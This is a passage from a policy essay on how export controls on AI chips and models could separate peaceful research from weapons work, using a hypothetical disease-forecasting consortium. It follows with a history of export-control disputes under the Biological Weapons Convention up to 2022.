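A licence requirement that leaves each laboratory with a few fewer chips might be justified if it stops weapons work. But officials can avoid restricting peaceful research only if they can tell it from weapons work, or can check something simpler that separates the two nearly as well.

Suppose that universities in Brazil, Kenya, Malaysia, Germany and China want to train a model that forecasts outbreaks of dengue and other diseases from case reports, weather and travel data. They need 200 H100s for 30 days, or

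200 × 24 × 30 = 144,000 chip-hours

At the prices assumed in the previous section, the chips would cost $6 million to buy and $360,000 to rent, so the consortium plans to rent them in Frankfurt. Its members are honest about how they will use the chips and would like to prove it.

### What a training run reveals about its purpose

During training, a program makes predictions from a batch of examples, measures the error in those predictions, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The arithmetic is the same whatever the numbers stand for.

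Monitoring software records how hard the chips are working. NVIDIA (2026) describes a service, Fleet Intelligence, that tracks power, temperature, processor and memory use, and the links between chips. An analyst could probably infer from these records that 200 chips had worked together for a month, which looks more like training a model than answering users' questions, but she could not infer what the model forecasts.

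Finding out what a model does would require its code and data. An epidemiologist with both could say with some confidence that the model predicts the spread of disease. Even then, a health ministry could use its forecasts to decide where to send vaccines, while a military planner might want them for other reasons. A model's purpose depends partly on what people do with it later, which no record of its training can contain.

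Software that guessed at purpose would also accuse a great many innocent people. Suppose it flagged 90 per cent of prohibited projects and only 5 per cent of harmless ones, and that one project in a thousand was prohibited. Among 100,000 projects it would flag 90 of the 100 prohibited ones and 4,995 of the others. The chance that a flagged project was prohibited would be

90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8 per cent

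The cautious official who refuses any risk above 1 per cent would therefore turn away all 5,085. (The error rates are invented, and probably flattering.)

Size is more informative. At the chips' theoretical 16-bit speed, the consortium's run comes to

144,000 × 3,600 × 989.4 × 10¹² ≈ 5.1 × 10²³ operations

which is about a two-hundredth of a frontier training run, so an official can rule out a frontier model at once. The location of the chips shows whose inspectors can reach them and whether they have gone to an embargoed country. The customer's identity shows who will answer for the work and what they have done before. Most designs for controls rely on these three facts because purpose is so hard to observe.

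### Quantity thresholds

A threshold exempts small users from checks so that officials can concentrate on large ones. The consortium's chips total about 3.2 million TPP, roughly a quarter of BIS's limit for data centres with Chinese customers. Even if BIS attributed all 3.2 million to the Chinese partner, the project would not reach the limit by itself. The consortium would only have to disclose how many chips it wanted.

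Officials like facts that they can verify. In its rule on chip factories, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) explained that customers may misstate what their chips can do, so controls would work better if they relied on facts such as the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. The same rule shows that a transistor threshold can miss some chips of concern. BIS had told factories to be suspicious of certain products with more than 50 billion transistors, but later concluded that chips with fewer could also exceed its performance limit.

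A bigger problem is that weapons design may need less computing than a disease model and much less than a harmless climate model. Counting chips under safeguards has the same problem.

BIS limits computing speed rather than total use. Under its limit, 758 H100s can run all year and supply 6.6 million chip-hours, 46 times what the consortium needs. But the consortium would exceed the limit if it used 1,000 chips to finish in six days, even though it would use the same 144,000 chip-hours. An annual allowance of chip-hours would be fairer to short projects, but it would require someone to record how long each customer used the chips, while a limit on speed only requires counting them.

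If the same threshold applied to everyone, any researcher with a small project could meet it, regardless of nationality, whereas BIS's current limit depends on the customer's origin. However, no threshold would help the Kenyan partner pay.

### Pre-approved institutions

BIS can also vet an institution once and then let it receive chips without a licence for each order. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the November rule abolished the data-centre version of this "validated end user" programme but kept the general one. Chip designers have a similar route, in which a committee of officials decides which designers to approve, and factories may then rely on those designers' statements about their products.

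Through vetting, officials can learn facts that smuggling prosecutions do not reveal, such as whether a university works for the armed forces. The university would not have to submit each research project, but officials would learn little from vetting about what its scientists ran on the chips after approval.

Vetting favours large institutions because they can spread the work across more projects. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that an ordinary licence application takes 29.7 minutes. That may be accurate for the form itself, but an exporter seeking case-by-case review for China must also describe how the buyer secures its building, checks its customers and limits what those customers can rent. If gathering similar evidence took a university 200 hours, the work would average ten hours per project at a university with twenty projects, compared with 200 hours at a university with only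 one.

Officials can also approve the wrong buyer. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) carries a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a Chinese company that the Commerce Department cleared to assemble H200s into servers. Reporters found its listed address empty. According to Chinese corporate records, its owners had ties to an investment fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024, and two analysts believed the company might be a front. This is evidence of poor vetting more than of limits to what vetting can detect, since one visit would have revealed the empty building.

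Universities should be easier to check, because they have campuses, students and published work, but officials still need to verify that an application is really for research. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that purchases through research initiatives were among the routes by which restricted chips reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The article does not give the number of chips that took that route.

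If BIS based approval on conduct, every university would have the same chance to qualify, but in practice approval schemes tend to reintroduce nationality as a criterion. Chip designers can use a temporary route while BIS considers their applications, but only if they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain listed countries. Holland & Knight point out that this excludes Israeli designers. Under a similar scheme for universities, the consortium's German member might qualify at once, while its Kenyan member would have to wait however good its record was. The Chinese member would be excluded, and the others would have to choose between working with it and using the chips.

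### Rented computing with customer checks

A company that rents out chips can check who its customers are, record what they use and close an account. It could confirm that the consortium had run 200 chips for the agreed 30 days. If the chips were still running after 90 days, the company would have a reason to ask questions.

The November rule already makes chip suppliers ask how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries whose companies fall under the rule. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that two American customers had Chinese owners, so an address alone is not enough to establish ownership. But Chinese ownership does not establish a prohibited purpose, and the CBS finding does not prove misuse.

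These checks suit companies better than public science. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises providers to establish who signs the contract, who ultimately benefits from the computing and where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The German university could sign for the consortium, but the beneficiaries would be the health ministries of five countries and, once the scientists published their results, anyone who read them. A state university also has no parent company, so a provider might have to treat the Chinese government as the owner of one partner.

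The provider has to repeat the checks over time. National Law Review explains that chips already in a foreign data centre can come under the control later if their use changes. The consortium would have to report new partners, and perhaps new students with logins. This could take a few hours for five universities and much longer for a network of fifty.

BIS accepts a declared purpose in one case, the exclusion for commercial recommender systems. Holland & Knight quote the condition that such systems be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose, and Legal 500 adds that the exclusion does not cover systems with generative models. BIS could write a similar exclusion for research and require the consortium to declare its partners, its aims and its 144,000 chip-hours, with penalties for false declarations.

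BIS excluded recommender systems because it considers them less of a threat. That is some reason to deny the exclusion to a disease model, but much less reason to deny it to a group that forecasts floods or studies galaxies.

Whether customer checks treat researchers equally depends on what counts as failing them. Any researcher can prove her identity and stay within an agreed number of hours, but the Chinese epidemiologist cannot change who owns her university, so a check that fails her because of its ownership does not treat her equally. Of the options discussed so far, renting does the most to give poorer scientists comparable capacity, because the Kenyan partner has to find its share of $360,000 instead of $6 million, or nothing if someone offers free time.

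### Location checks and other functions on the chip

Chips can take part in their own inspection. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so the time between question and answer limits how far away the chip can be:

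greatest distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If one of the consortium's chips responds to a server in Frankfurt after 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of that server. It can't be in Beijing, since a response from there would take at least 78 milliseconds.

The method needs servers near the chips. A chip in Nairobi is about 6,300 kilometres from Frankfurt, so its reply to a server there would only show that it was somewhere inside a circle that also contains Moscow and Tehran. Installing a server in Kenya would solve the problem.

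Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that NVIDIA had privately shown its own version as an optional update. By May 2026 the company had made Fleet Intelligence generally available, and on 30 November it announced that it would require the tool at non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. NVIDIA said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the millions the company has sold. It also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

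TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no starting date and did not explain how it would verify locations for audits. Fleet Intelligence collects measurements on the H100's generation of chips, but it can cryptographically check the hardware's authenticity only on newer chips. The consortium's H100s would therefore provide weaker evidence than a richer laboratory's newer chips.

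Gomes proposes functions that would record whether users follow agreed rules, but these still need research. Fleet Intelligence can't enforce any rules because, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, it can't disable chips or change how they behave.

As of early December 2026, no American statute requires location checks. The Chip Security Act would require them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass. Companies including NVIDIA had earlier called tracking chips untested and possibly infeasible, but NVIDIA's announcement that week makes it harder to maintain that tracking is infeasible.

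*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which contains a June version of the act, would give the Commerce Department a year to require some means of verifying that exported data-centre chips have not gone to a country of concern. Either a delay test or a visit from an inspector who counts the chips would be enough, and the visit may be the cheapest option for a university with one machine room. The amendment would not direct the department to require a "kill switch" or hardware changes for location checks.

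For the consortium, all this would establish only that 200 chips were in Frankfurt. It would not show whether the scientists were forecasting dengue or designing missiles, or whether they logged in from Nairobi or Beijing. Location checks therefore address hardware smuggling, the danger for which prosecutors have the most evidence, but not the purpose for which the chips are used.

The main burden on honest users would come from failed checks. The June text would let the department demand a report if a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip was where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. A laboratory with frequent power cuts would have to explain more failed checks than one with a reliable supply, even if it had done nothing wrong.

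The June text is also explicitly unequal. It exempts chips inside the United States and lets the department set different requirements for different regions and buyers. An American data-centre operator could vouch for its own chips, but a foreign one could do so only after the department found it reliable. But the department would also have to tell Congress whether it recommended more flexible controls for chips that carry the checks. If it did, and BIS agreed, a university in São Paulo might get easier access by accepting a check. That would give access in exchange for safeguards, though the text requires only a recommendation.

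### Shared facilities and peer review

Unlike the options so far, a shared facility lets reviewers judge the research itself, because scientists who apply for computing time have to explain how they will use it. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme, for example, awards supercomputer time through peer review and accepts proposals from abroad.

The consortium would describe its data, its method and why it needed 144,000 chip-hours. An epidemiologist would notice if the model made no sense, and a computing specialist would notice if it needed only a tenth of the chips. Facility staff could then compare the approved plan with the programs that ran. This can provide better evidence of purpose than the other options because the reviewers understand the subject and the facility controls the machines.

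It also takes scientists the most time. They may wait months for a decision, and they must show unpublished ideas to people who may be competitors. A consortium trying to forecast an ongoing outbreak might not get its chips until the outbreak had ended, unless the facility reserved some computing time for emergencies.

Peer reviewers select proposals for scientific merit, which doesn't show whether the research is safe. An excellent proposal may have a military sponsor. Few reviewers are trained to catch misuse, so a facility would also need security specialists for the small number of worrying projects. Applicants could still deceive reviewers about what they meant to do with the finished model.

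A shared facility can judge every proposal by the same criteria, based on the scientists' work. If the computing time is free, it also gives the Kenyan group nearly the same capacity as the German one. Reviewers may still prefer famous universities, and when there isn't enough computing time for every good proposal, the facility has to refuse harmless work too. Publishing the criteria and the share of successful applicants from each country would at least make any bias visible.

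A facility founded by treaty could give scientists from member states a right to apply, which would satisfy governments that want equality to follow from treaty membership. That right would not help an epidemiologist whose government had not joined. The host's law might also restrict access, and if a facility in Frankfurt used American chips, peer-review approval from the consortium would not count as an exemption from BIS's rules.

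### Open, hosted and vetted access to models

Model weights are harder to control than chips, which an inspector can count and an operator can switch off. If the consortium's finished model has 7 billion weights of two bytes each, it takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. If the scientists put the weights online, they can later take down their own copy, but they can't retrieve anybody else's. A chip supplier that makes a mistake can refuse the next shipment, whereas one release of weights may be enough for every future user.

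That makes caution reasonable, but open release has large benefits for equality. Nobody selects the users, so a hospital in Kinshasa can download the same file as one in Boston. Its researchers can retrain the model on local cases and keep using it after their funding ends. Running a model usually takes far fewer chips than training it. If the consortium could start from a suitable open model and needed only a tenth as much new training, its bill would fall from $360,000 to $36,000. But the developer cannot know who is using the weights or stop them.

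With hosted model access, where the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can keep records, refuse some requests and close the account of someone who misuses the model. But researchers then depend on a company that may change or withdraw the model before another laboratory has repeated their experiment. Hospitals may also be unable to send patient records to a server abroad.

Vetted access lies between these two. A developer may give weights to named researchers, or let them do more on its servers than ordinary customers can. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to academics who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights publicly. Even if Meta chose the recipients carefully, the restriction depended on every one of them keeping the weights private. Access on the developer's servers is safer because the developer can end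 it.

In 2026 developers limited who could use some models, mainly because of the models' hacking abilities. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview first to a group of partners and about forty other organisations that build or maintain important software. The partners it named were large American companies and the Linux Foundation, and none was a university. In February, OpenAI had begun Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which individuals could prove their identity and ask for fewer restrictions on security work. A foreign academic could in principle qualify if OpenAI served her country, but it did not serve China.

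These choices make sense for fixing software before criminals attack it. They are a poor model for science in general, because an epidemiologist doesn't maintain critical software and a company doesn't have to explain why it turned her down. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve organisations whose majority owners are in places it doesn't support, including China, wherever those organisations operate. Now that the American control on weights is gone, access depends in large part on company policies like this. A developer could give foreign academics fairer access without releasing the weights by publishing its criteria, letting any university apply and giving reasons for refusals.

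The consortium would probably want to publish its disease model. If tests suggested that the model could help someone cause harm, the consortium could instead host the forecasts for health ministries and give selected epidemiologists deeper access. But if the five partners had trained the model together in the usual way, each would already have a copy. The consortium would have to decide before training began whether to keep the weights from the Chinese university or any other partner.

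### Privacy and verification

The more an inspector needs to know about a project's purpose, the more its researchers have to disclose. A count of chips reveals almost nothing private. Customer checks reveal who works with whom, a rival may be able to infer from usage records how fast a project is moving, and the code may contain unpublished ideas. For a disease model, the most sensitive item is the patient data. European law restricts the transfer of patients' records to other countries, and Chinese law restricts exports of important data, so neither a European nor a Chinese partner could simply send its files to an inspector in Washington.

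Monitoring chips can also reveal information that states want to keep secret. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could give the United States a backdoor into secure systems. NVIDIA denied that they could. A government may be uneasy even if it doesn't believe there is a backdoor, because a foreign company that knows where a country's chips are and how heavily they are used knows a good deal about that country's laboratories.

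One reply is that inspectors can verify some facts without seeing the rest. TRT World cites security specialists who say that location checks need not compromise customers' confidentiality. NVIDIA has also published the code of Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install, so they can see what information it sends, though they can't see what happens to that information afterwards. The June text of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. The text has more detail on protecting confidentiality when designing later improvements than on who may read that record.

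Special chips might eventually be able to examine a program in a sealed part of their memory and report only whether it met an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of the training run. The consortium's dengue data would stay private. This works only for rules that a computer can test, such as "no more than 10²⁴ operations", and encryption cannot make a rule like "only for peaceful purposes" testable.

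Others would have an independent auditor, bound to secrecy and acceptable to all five countries, read the code in Frankfurt and take away only a yes-or-no answer. This protects scientists from a rival government, but both sides have to trust the auditor, and BIS would have to accept a verdict without seeing the evidence. Governments may object to that, even though they ask applicants to accept refusals based on secret intelligence.

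Disclosure requirements can also increase with risk. A project as small as the consortium's might disclose only its size, location and members, and publish a description of its aims, while a project a hundred times larger would let an auditor inspect its code. Most scientists would then keep their privacy. An official mainly worried about weapons design could reasonably object that small projects are the ones that concern her. To satisfy her, the consortium would have to let someone read its code before training and track how it used the forecasts for years afterwards, which is more than most governments ask of their own universities.

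## Export controls and cooperation in the biological weapons treaty, 1971 to 2022

Governments have struggled for half a century to tell peaceful from hostile uses of biological equipment. A fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes, can produce a vaccine or anthrax, and the equipment itself does not show which its owner intends. The BWC both bans assistance with biological weapons and promises exchange for peaceful purposes, but its parties have never set up an inspectorate to check how equipment is used. Governments that promised peaceful researchers access to AI chips today would start from much the same position. The nuclear treaty is a poorer match because its inspectors can weigh uranium, whereas a laboratory can grow a new stock of bacteria from a single vial. BWC parties have at least agreed on what to prohibit, which governments have not done for AI.

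### Articles III and X

Article I of the convention bans microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Because the ban depends on purpose, the same vial may be lawful in one laboratory and unlawful in another. Article III forbids each party to transfer prohibited items to any recipient, or to assist, encourage or induce any state or international organisation to make or acquire them.

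In the first paragraph of Article X, the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biological agents and toxins, and each has a right to take part in that exchange. Parties "in a position to do so" must also cooperate in developing and applying discoveries, for example to prevent disease. The second paragraph requires parties to carry out the convention in a way designed "to avoid hampering" economic or technological development and peaceful cooperation.

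The two articles are compatible, since one concerns weapons and the other peaceful work, but a supplier that is unsure of a buyer's purpose may not know how to comply with both. Suppose a state vaccine institute orders a 500-litre fermenter, and the exporting government thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the institute will use it for weapons. Granting the licence may help a weapons programme, but refusing it probably withholds the kind of exchange that Article X promises. The convention does not say how large a risk justifies refusal or who should decide.

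The parties review the convention about every five years. In 2011 the Seventh Review Conference repeated earlier wording on Article III and peaceful transfers, which left both questions open. Iran later revived that wording in the working group.

### From "avoid hampering" to a duty to assist

Article X attracted little attention at first. The Soviet Union's allies proposed it in 1971, two years into the negotiations, in wording that largely followed the nuclear treaty. Non-aligned states, including Brazil, then proposed the duty to cooperate in developing and applying discoveries, and apparently met little opposition. The article offered countries that had never considered a biological weapons programme something in return for joining.

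As the Non-Aligned Movement gained influence, its members put more weight on practical help. From the second review conference in 1986 onwards, the parties agreed on lists of specific measures, which came to include training, disease surveillance and the capacity to produce vaccines. Many developing states now regard this help as what they are due under a bargain. Many Western governments think that the convention is mainly about disarmament, and that cooperation under it should therefore concentrate on deliberate disease and on the laws and laboratory security that prevent it.

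The first paragraph of Article X contains a duty to cooperate, so the wording does not support the argument by some experts that the article was only ever meant to keep the treaty from obstructing legitimate work. The duty is limited, because "in a position to do so" leaves each donor to judge what it can provide. A state therefore does not break Article X whenever another party has an unmet request. On that reading, a single laboratory's lack of basic equipment would put every party in breach.

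### The Australia Group

During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq made chemical weapons with materials and equipment that it had bought partly from Western companies. In 1985 Australia brought together exporting countries that wanted to align their controls on such goods. These countries became the Australia Group, which added biological items in the early 1990s. Members adopt the group's common lists by consensus. The equipment list covers, for instance, fermenters of 20 litres or more that can grow dangerous microbes without letting them escape into the air. Exporting a listed item requires a licence from the exporting member, which may well grant it.

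Members also tell one another about refusals. If one has refused a sale, another that receives an essentially identical order must consult it before granting a licence. Members call this the "no undercut" policy, and it matters more to a buyer than the lists do. Suppose that three members could each supply the fermenter and that each wrongly refuses one honest buyer in twenty. If they decided independently, all three would refuse the same honest institute with a probability of

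0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or once in 8,000 cases. If the other two always followed the first refusal, it would happen once in twenty. But sharing refusals also makes it harder for a dishonest buyer to shop around. If each supplier would catch 70 per cent of such buyers by itself, one who tried all three would succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 per cent

compared with 30 per cent if the others followed the first. Real members only have to consult, so the effect is probably smaller in both directions.

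Critics object that exporters write the rules for everyone else and that the burden falls mostly on developing states outside the group. They also complain that members share their reasons for a refusal with one another but not with the buyer, who therefore cannot contest the decision or fix whatever worried the supplier. Iran is among the fiercest critics, although Iraq had gassed Iranian soldiers.

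The group's members point to their separate duties under Article III, and add that their lists are public and that they refuse few applications. Public lists are a good answer to the complaint about hidden rules, but the complaint about hidden reasons remains, since an institute can see from a list that its fermenter needs a licence and still not know why it never received one. India helped lead the campaign against the group in the 1990s but joined it in January 2018, so at least part of its objection may have been to being left out.

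### Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, contains a stronger promise. Its Article XI repeats the right to the fullest possible exchange. It also forbids parties to maintain restrictions among themselves that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" and would impede peaceful trade and research in chemistry. The ban covers restrictions in other international agreements. Parties must also review their trade rules to make them consistent with the convention. China later used the quoted phrase in its General Assembly resolutions on export controls.

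The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation with inspectors, which the BWC lacks. It also gives members a trading advantage, because since 2000 it has barred them from selling one class of chemicals to states outside the convention, with small exceptions.

Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not end the Australia Group's chemical controls. In August 1992, near the end of the negotiations, Australia said on the group's behalf that members would review those controls, with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied with the convention. Members could later argue that they were not satisfied that every party complied. A government that had relied on the statement could argue that suppliers had used it to win support for the convention and then kept their controls. Each exporting state still decides on its own licences, and the convention's inspectors do not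 rule on refusals. Suppliers therefore kept their national discretion despite an explicit promise of access backed by inspection.

### The Ad Hoc Group's proposals

In September 1994 the BWC's parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a protocol, a legally binding addition to the convention. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2023), the convention's secretariat, lists four subjects in the mandate: definitions, confidence-building measures, compliance, and the full implementation of Article X. According to Ward's *The BWC Protocol* (2004), Western states cared most about compliance, Russia demanded the part on definitions, and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on Article X. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, so he knew the talks well but was not a neutral observer.

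The *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997) lists 51 parties at the March 1997 session. Only three were African: Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Egypt and Morocco, which had signed but not ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, also attended. Many of the poorest countries, which had the most to gain from assistance, were absent from the negotiations over it.

In 1994 China and others called for an end to all restrictions on transfers between parties. By August 2000 a draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group included a requirement for "universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory" agreements on transferring sensitive technology, in the square brackets that mark disputed text. A more detailed plan came mainly from Iran, India, Pakistan and China. If a vaccine institute wanted to buy a fermenter, for example, its government would certify that the fermenter was for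 peaceful use, and the exporting state would then have to license it. An exporter with doubts could ask for consultations. If these failed, the buyer's state could take the refusal to a panel of independent experts, whose majority vote would be binding. Parties would also have to "invalidate" existing export control groups that they considered discriminatory, which meant the Australia Group.

The Non-Aligned Movement also wanted a Cooperation Committee to review how richer states carried out Article X and make recommendations to all the parties. Western governments feared it would become a platform for criticising their aid programmes and demanding more money. They eventually accepted a committee in principle, but the United States wanted it open to every party and able to act only by consensus, which would have given each member a veto. The Non-Aligned Movement wanted seats distributed by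 region and decisions by majority.

Other proposals would have obliged rich states to help pay for laboratories and vaccine plants, or given assistance priority over inspection. Ward describes a 1999 proposal to reduce the number of random visits to declared sites if the protocol's staff received more requests for technical help than planned. If the staff could make 40 visits a year and 40 laboratories asked for advice on safety or manufacturing, they would make no random visits. Ward takes this as proof that many delegations did not care about biological weapons. But a country with a cholera outbreak and no weapons programme might well have gained more from the advice than from a random visit.

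Exporters objected most to the panel. A government that had refused the fermenter because of an intercepted message would have to show the message to the panel or lose the case, and showing it could expose the source. The panel would also ask why the government had not requested an inspection. If inspectors had visited and found nothing, the buyer would claim that the visit proved its innocence. Ward adds that a certificate from a government suspected of running a weapons programme is worth very little.

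The two sides also wanted very different standards of proof. The cautious official in earlier sections refuses any export with a risk above 1 per cent. By Ward's account, the panel would have required her government to show that the buyer was doing prohibited work. She would then lose almost every case in which she had refused over a 2 per cent risk, including the two in a hundred in which she was right. A panel could instead have heard secret evidence in private and asked whether she had reasonable grounds, but exporters would still have had to trust its members with that evidence.

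Ward calls the whole plan a "proliferator's paradise" and suspects that Iran, and perhaps China, wanted equipment for weapons. He infers these motives, mostly tentatively, from the two countries' positions and from American suspicions about their programmes. Even if those who proposed the panel had meant well, a dishonest state could have exploited its weakness.

### Why the protocol failed

On 30 March 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text. According to Ward, it largely sidestepped the demands on export controls, and supporters of those demands immediately said so. China called for the abolition of discriminatory export control arrangements, and Iran indicated that there would be no protocol unless the parties settled the issue of transfers. On 4 May, seven states issued a *Joint statement on the process of the BTWC Ad Hoc Group Negotiations* (2001).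 Ward reports that they asked to return to the older draft with all its brackets. The journal Disarmament Diplomacy listed six major issues still open after that spring's session: transfers, definitions, declarations, the follow-up to declarations, investigations and legal questions.

The United States rejected the text on 25 July 2001. The Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the full speech by the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, which is mostly about inspection. He said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and that governments would declare an almost random selection of them, of which inspectors would visit a random sample. If a country had 10,000 facilities, declared 200 and received visits at ten, inspectors would see one in a thousand. Mahley also argued that visits could expose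 commercial secrets and American research on defence against biological weapons, and that the text did not meet American conditions for ratification. He considered the chemical treaty a poor model because chemical weapons ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable plants, while almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. He concluded that no changes could make the text acceptable.

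In a separate passage, Mahley said that the convention was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty", and that any attempt to weaken existing export controls was "flatly unacceptable". He was answering a delegation's demand, made that week, that parties dissolve their other export control regimes once the protocol took effect. Two weeks earlier he had told Congress that export controls were a "lightning rod" for disagreement about the purpose of the talks, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

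Mahley rejected the protocol mainly because of his objections to inspection, which would have remained even if negotiators had deleted everything on export controls. Tóth had already left out the most far-reaching export demands, so the dispute over them cannot explain most of the American decision. If the text had included those demands, they would have been sufficient reason to reject it.

Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway, because Iran and others would have blocked any text that left the Australia Group alone. But Pearson, Dando and Sims point out in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that over 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part had just backed the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision. Some diplomats told the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, that certain delegations had endorsed the text only to "score cheap points",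 because they expected the Americans to reject it. Iran said afterwards that it was ready to negotiate on the text, but by then it could say so without risk. Under the consensus rule a single state could have stopped the protocol, so even 50 sincere supporters might not have been enough.

In its reply to Mahley, Iran pointed out an inconsistency in the US position. According to the Acronym Institute, Iran noted that the United States said the protocol was not about trade but criticised Iran for wanting to delete the references to commercial secrets. Iran also objected that Mahley seemed to give informal groups such as the Australia Group the same standing as treaties that all parties had negotiated.

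### Databases, reports and the same argument again

After 2001 the parties resumed regular meetings, but without a mandate to negotiate. Littlewood and Lentzos write in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) that China, Iran and Russia still blame the convention's weaknesses mainly on the American decision of July 2001. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China and Pakistan proposed an export control and cooperation regime under the convention itself in 2016.

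The arguments had changed little by September 2021, when the parties' experts discussed export controls in Geneva. Only nine of the 95 delegations present took part in it, according to the BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the 2020 Meeting of Experts on strengthening national implementation* (2021). Some again asked for multilaterally negotiated guidelines, and others said that licensing gives suppliers the confidence to sell. In another debate that day, some governments complained that sanctions were making it harder for them to build the national controls that the convention requires. If they are right, sanctions may be delaying controls that would reassure suppliers.

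The parties made more formal progress on matching needs with help. In 2011 they created a database where states can request or offer assistance. It later held 76 requests but only 30 offers, and the two did not match well. Most requests were for equipment, technology and stronger laboratories, while offers tended to be for advice on laws and on preventing proliferation. Offers are public, but only parties can see the requests, partly because a request can reveal a country's weaknesses.

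The same conference encouraged parties to report every two years on what they were doing under Article X. By 2024, 12 states and the European Union had submitted 39 reports. If about 180 parties had each reported in all six two-year periods from 2012 to 2023, there would have been

180 × 6 = 1,080 reports

so the actual number is less than 4 per cent of that. Neither the states that claim to give generously nor those that claim to receive little have put much on record. A regime for AI chips that relied on voluntary reports of licences and refusals might fare no better.

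### Interviews with delegates, 2024 to 2025

Biosecurity researchers at Johns Hopkins University tried to find out what lay behind the public positions. Between June 2024 and January 2025 they invited 170 individuals and offices in 85 countries to discuss Article X, and held 35 interviews with 48 people from 26 countries. Twenty-nine of the 48 worked on or with national delegations, nine came from international organisations, and ten were independent experts. The researchers promised not to attribute any remarks by name.

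Most interviewees supported export controls, whatever their region or their country's income. Delegates in particular described Articles III and X as complementary. Several interviewees, including some from the Non-Aligned Movement, thought controls help cooperation, because a supplier is more willing to sell to a country that manages the risks well. One said the Australia Group's rules have become the standard in practice, so importers know in advance what suppliers will expect.

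This support did not extend to how governments apply the controls. A non-aligned delegation said states could easily manipulate the controls to hamper legitimate work, and an independent expert noted that the dual-use risk behind them can justify almost any refusal. Some delegations still wanted a BWC export control regime or a body to settle disputes over refusals. Opponents said, as in 2001, that such a body would infringe their sovereignty and weaken their protections.

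Few interviewees had direct experience of sanctions. Several, including delegates from donor countries, called the complaints about refused transfers exaggerated, and pointed to health exemptions and to data showing very few refusals. Others said companies may turn customers away before anyone applies for a licence, which such data would miss. A company may not want to spend months on an exemption for one small order, or may fear trouble with a government in whose country it does business. One independent expert had seen significant barriers to buying equipment for medical research.

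Even accurate totals can hide a serious problem. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 applications and refuses 20 of them, or 0.2 per cent. If all 20 came from one institute that had applied 40 times, that institute has lost half of its orders and can hardly work, even though the supplier almost never refuses an application.

The interviews cannot show how common any of these views are among the parties. Most invitations to delegations went unanswered, and 13 delegations declined. The researchers could not interview several of the states that complain most about export controls and sanctions, so they used those states' public statements. The interviewees broadly supported controls, but some of the strongest critics were not among them. The interviews do confirm that non-aligned governments disagree among themselves.

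Nobody interviewed could name a partnership that came about through the database. States that needed help often went directly to the convention's secretariat, which looked for a donor and put the two in touch. This reportedly led to some successful partnerships, though the secretariat had few staff to spare for it.

### The 2022 decision

The Ninth Review Conference met in Geneva in late 2022, when relations between Russia and the West were at their worst in decades. According to *International cooperation and assistance at WG6* (2025), a CBW Events report by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, agreement on some kind of mechanism for Article X was key to consensus. The parties decided "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism, open to all of them, to support the full implementation of cooperation and assistance. They made a similar decision about a mechanism to review advances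 in science and technology.

The decision did not create either body. Its text, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), says that a new working group would first have to recommend how to set up the cooperation mechanism. The text mentions neither export controls nor refusals, so governments that wanted a modest training fund could support it, as could those that still hoped for a committee to examine why equipment such as a fermenter had not been delivered.

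## The biological weapons working group, 2023 to December 2026

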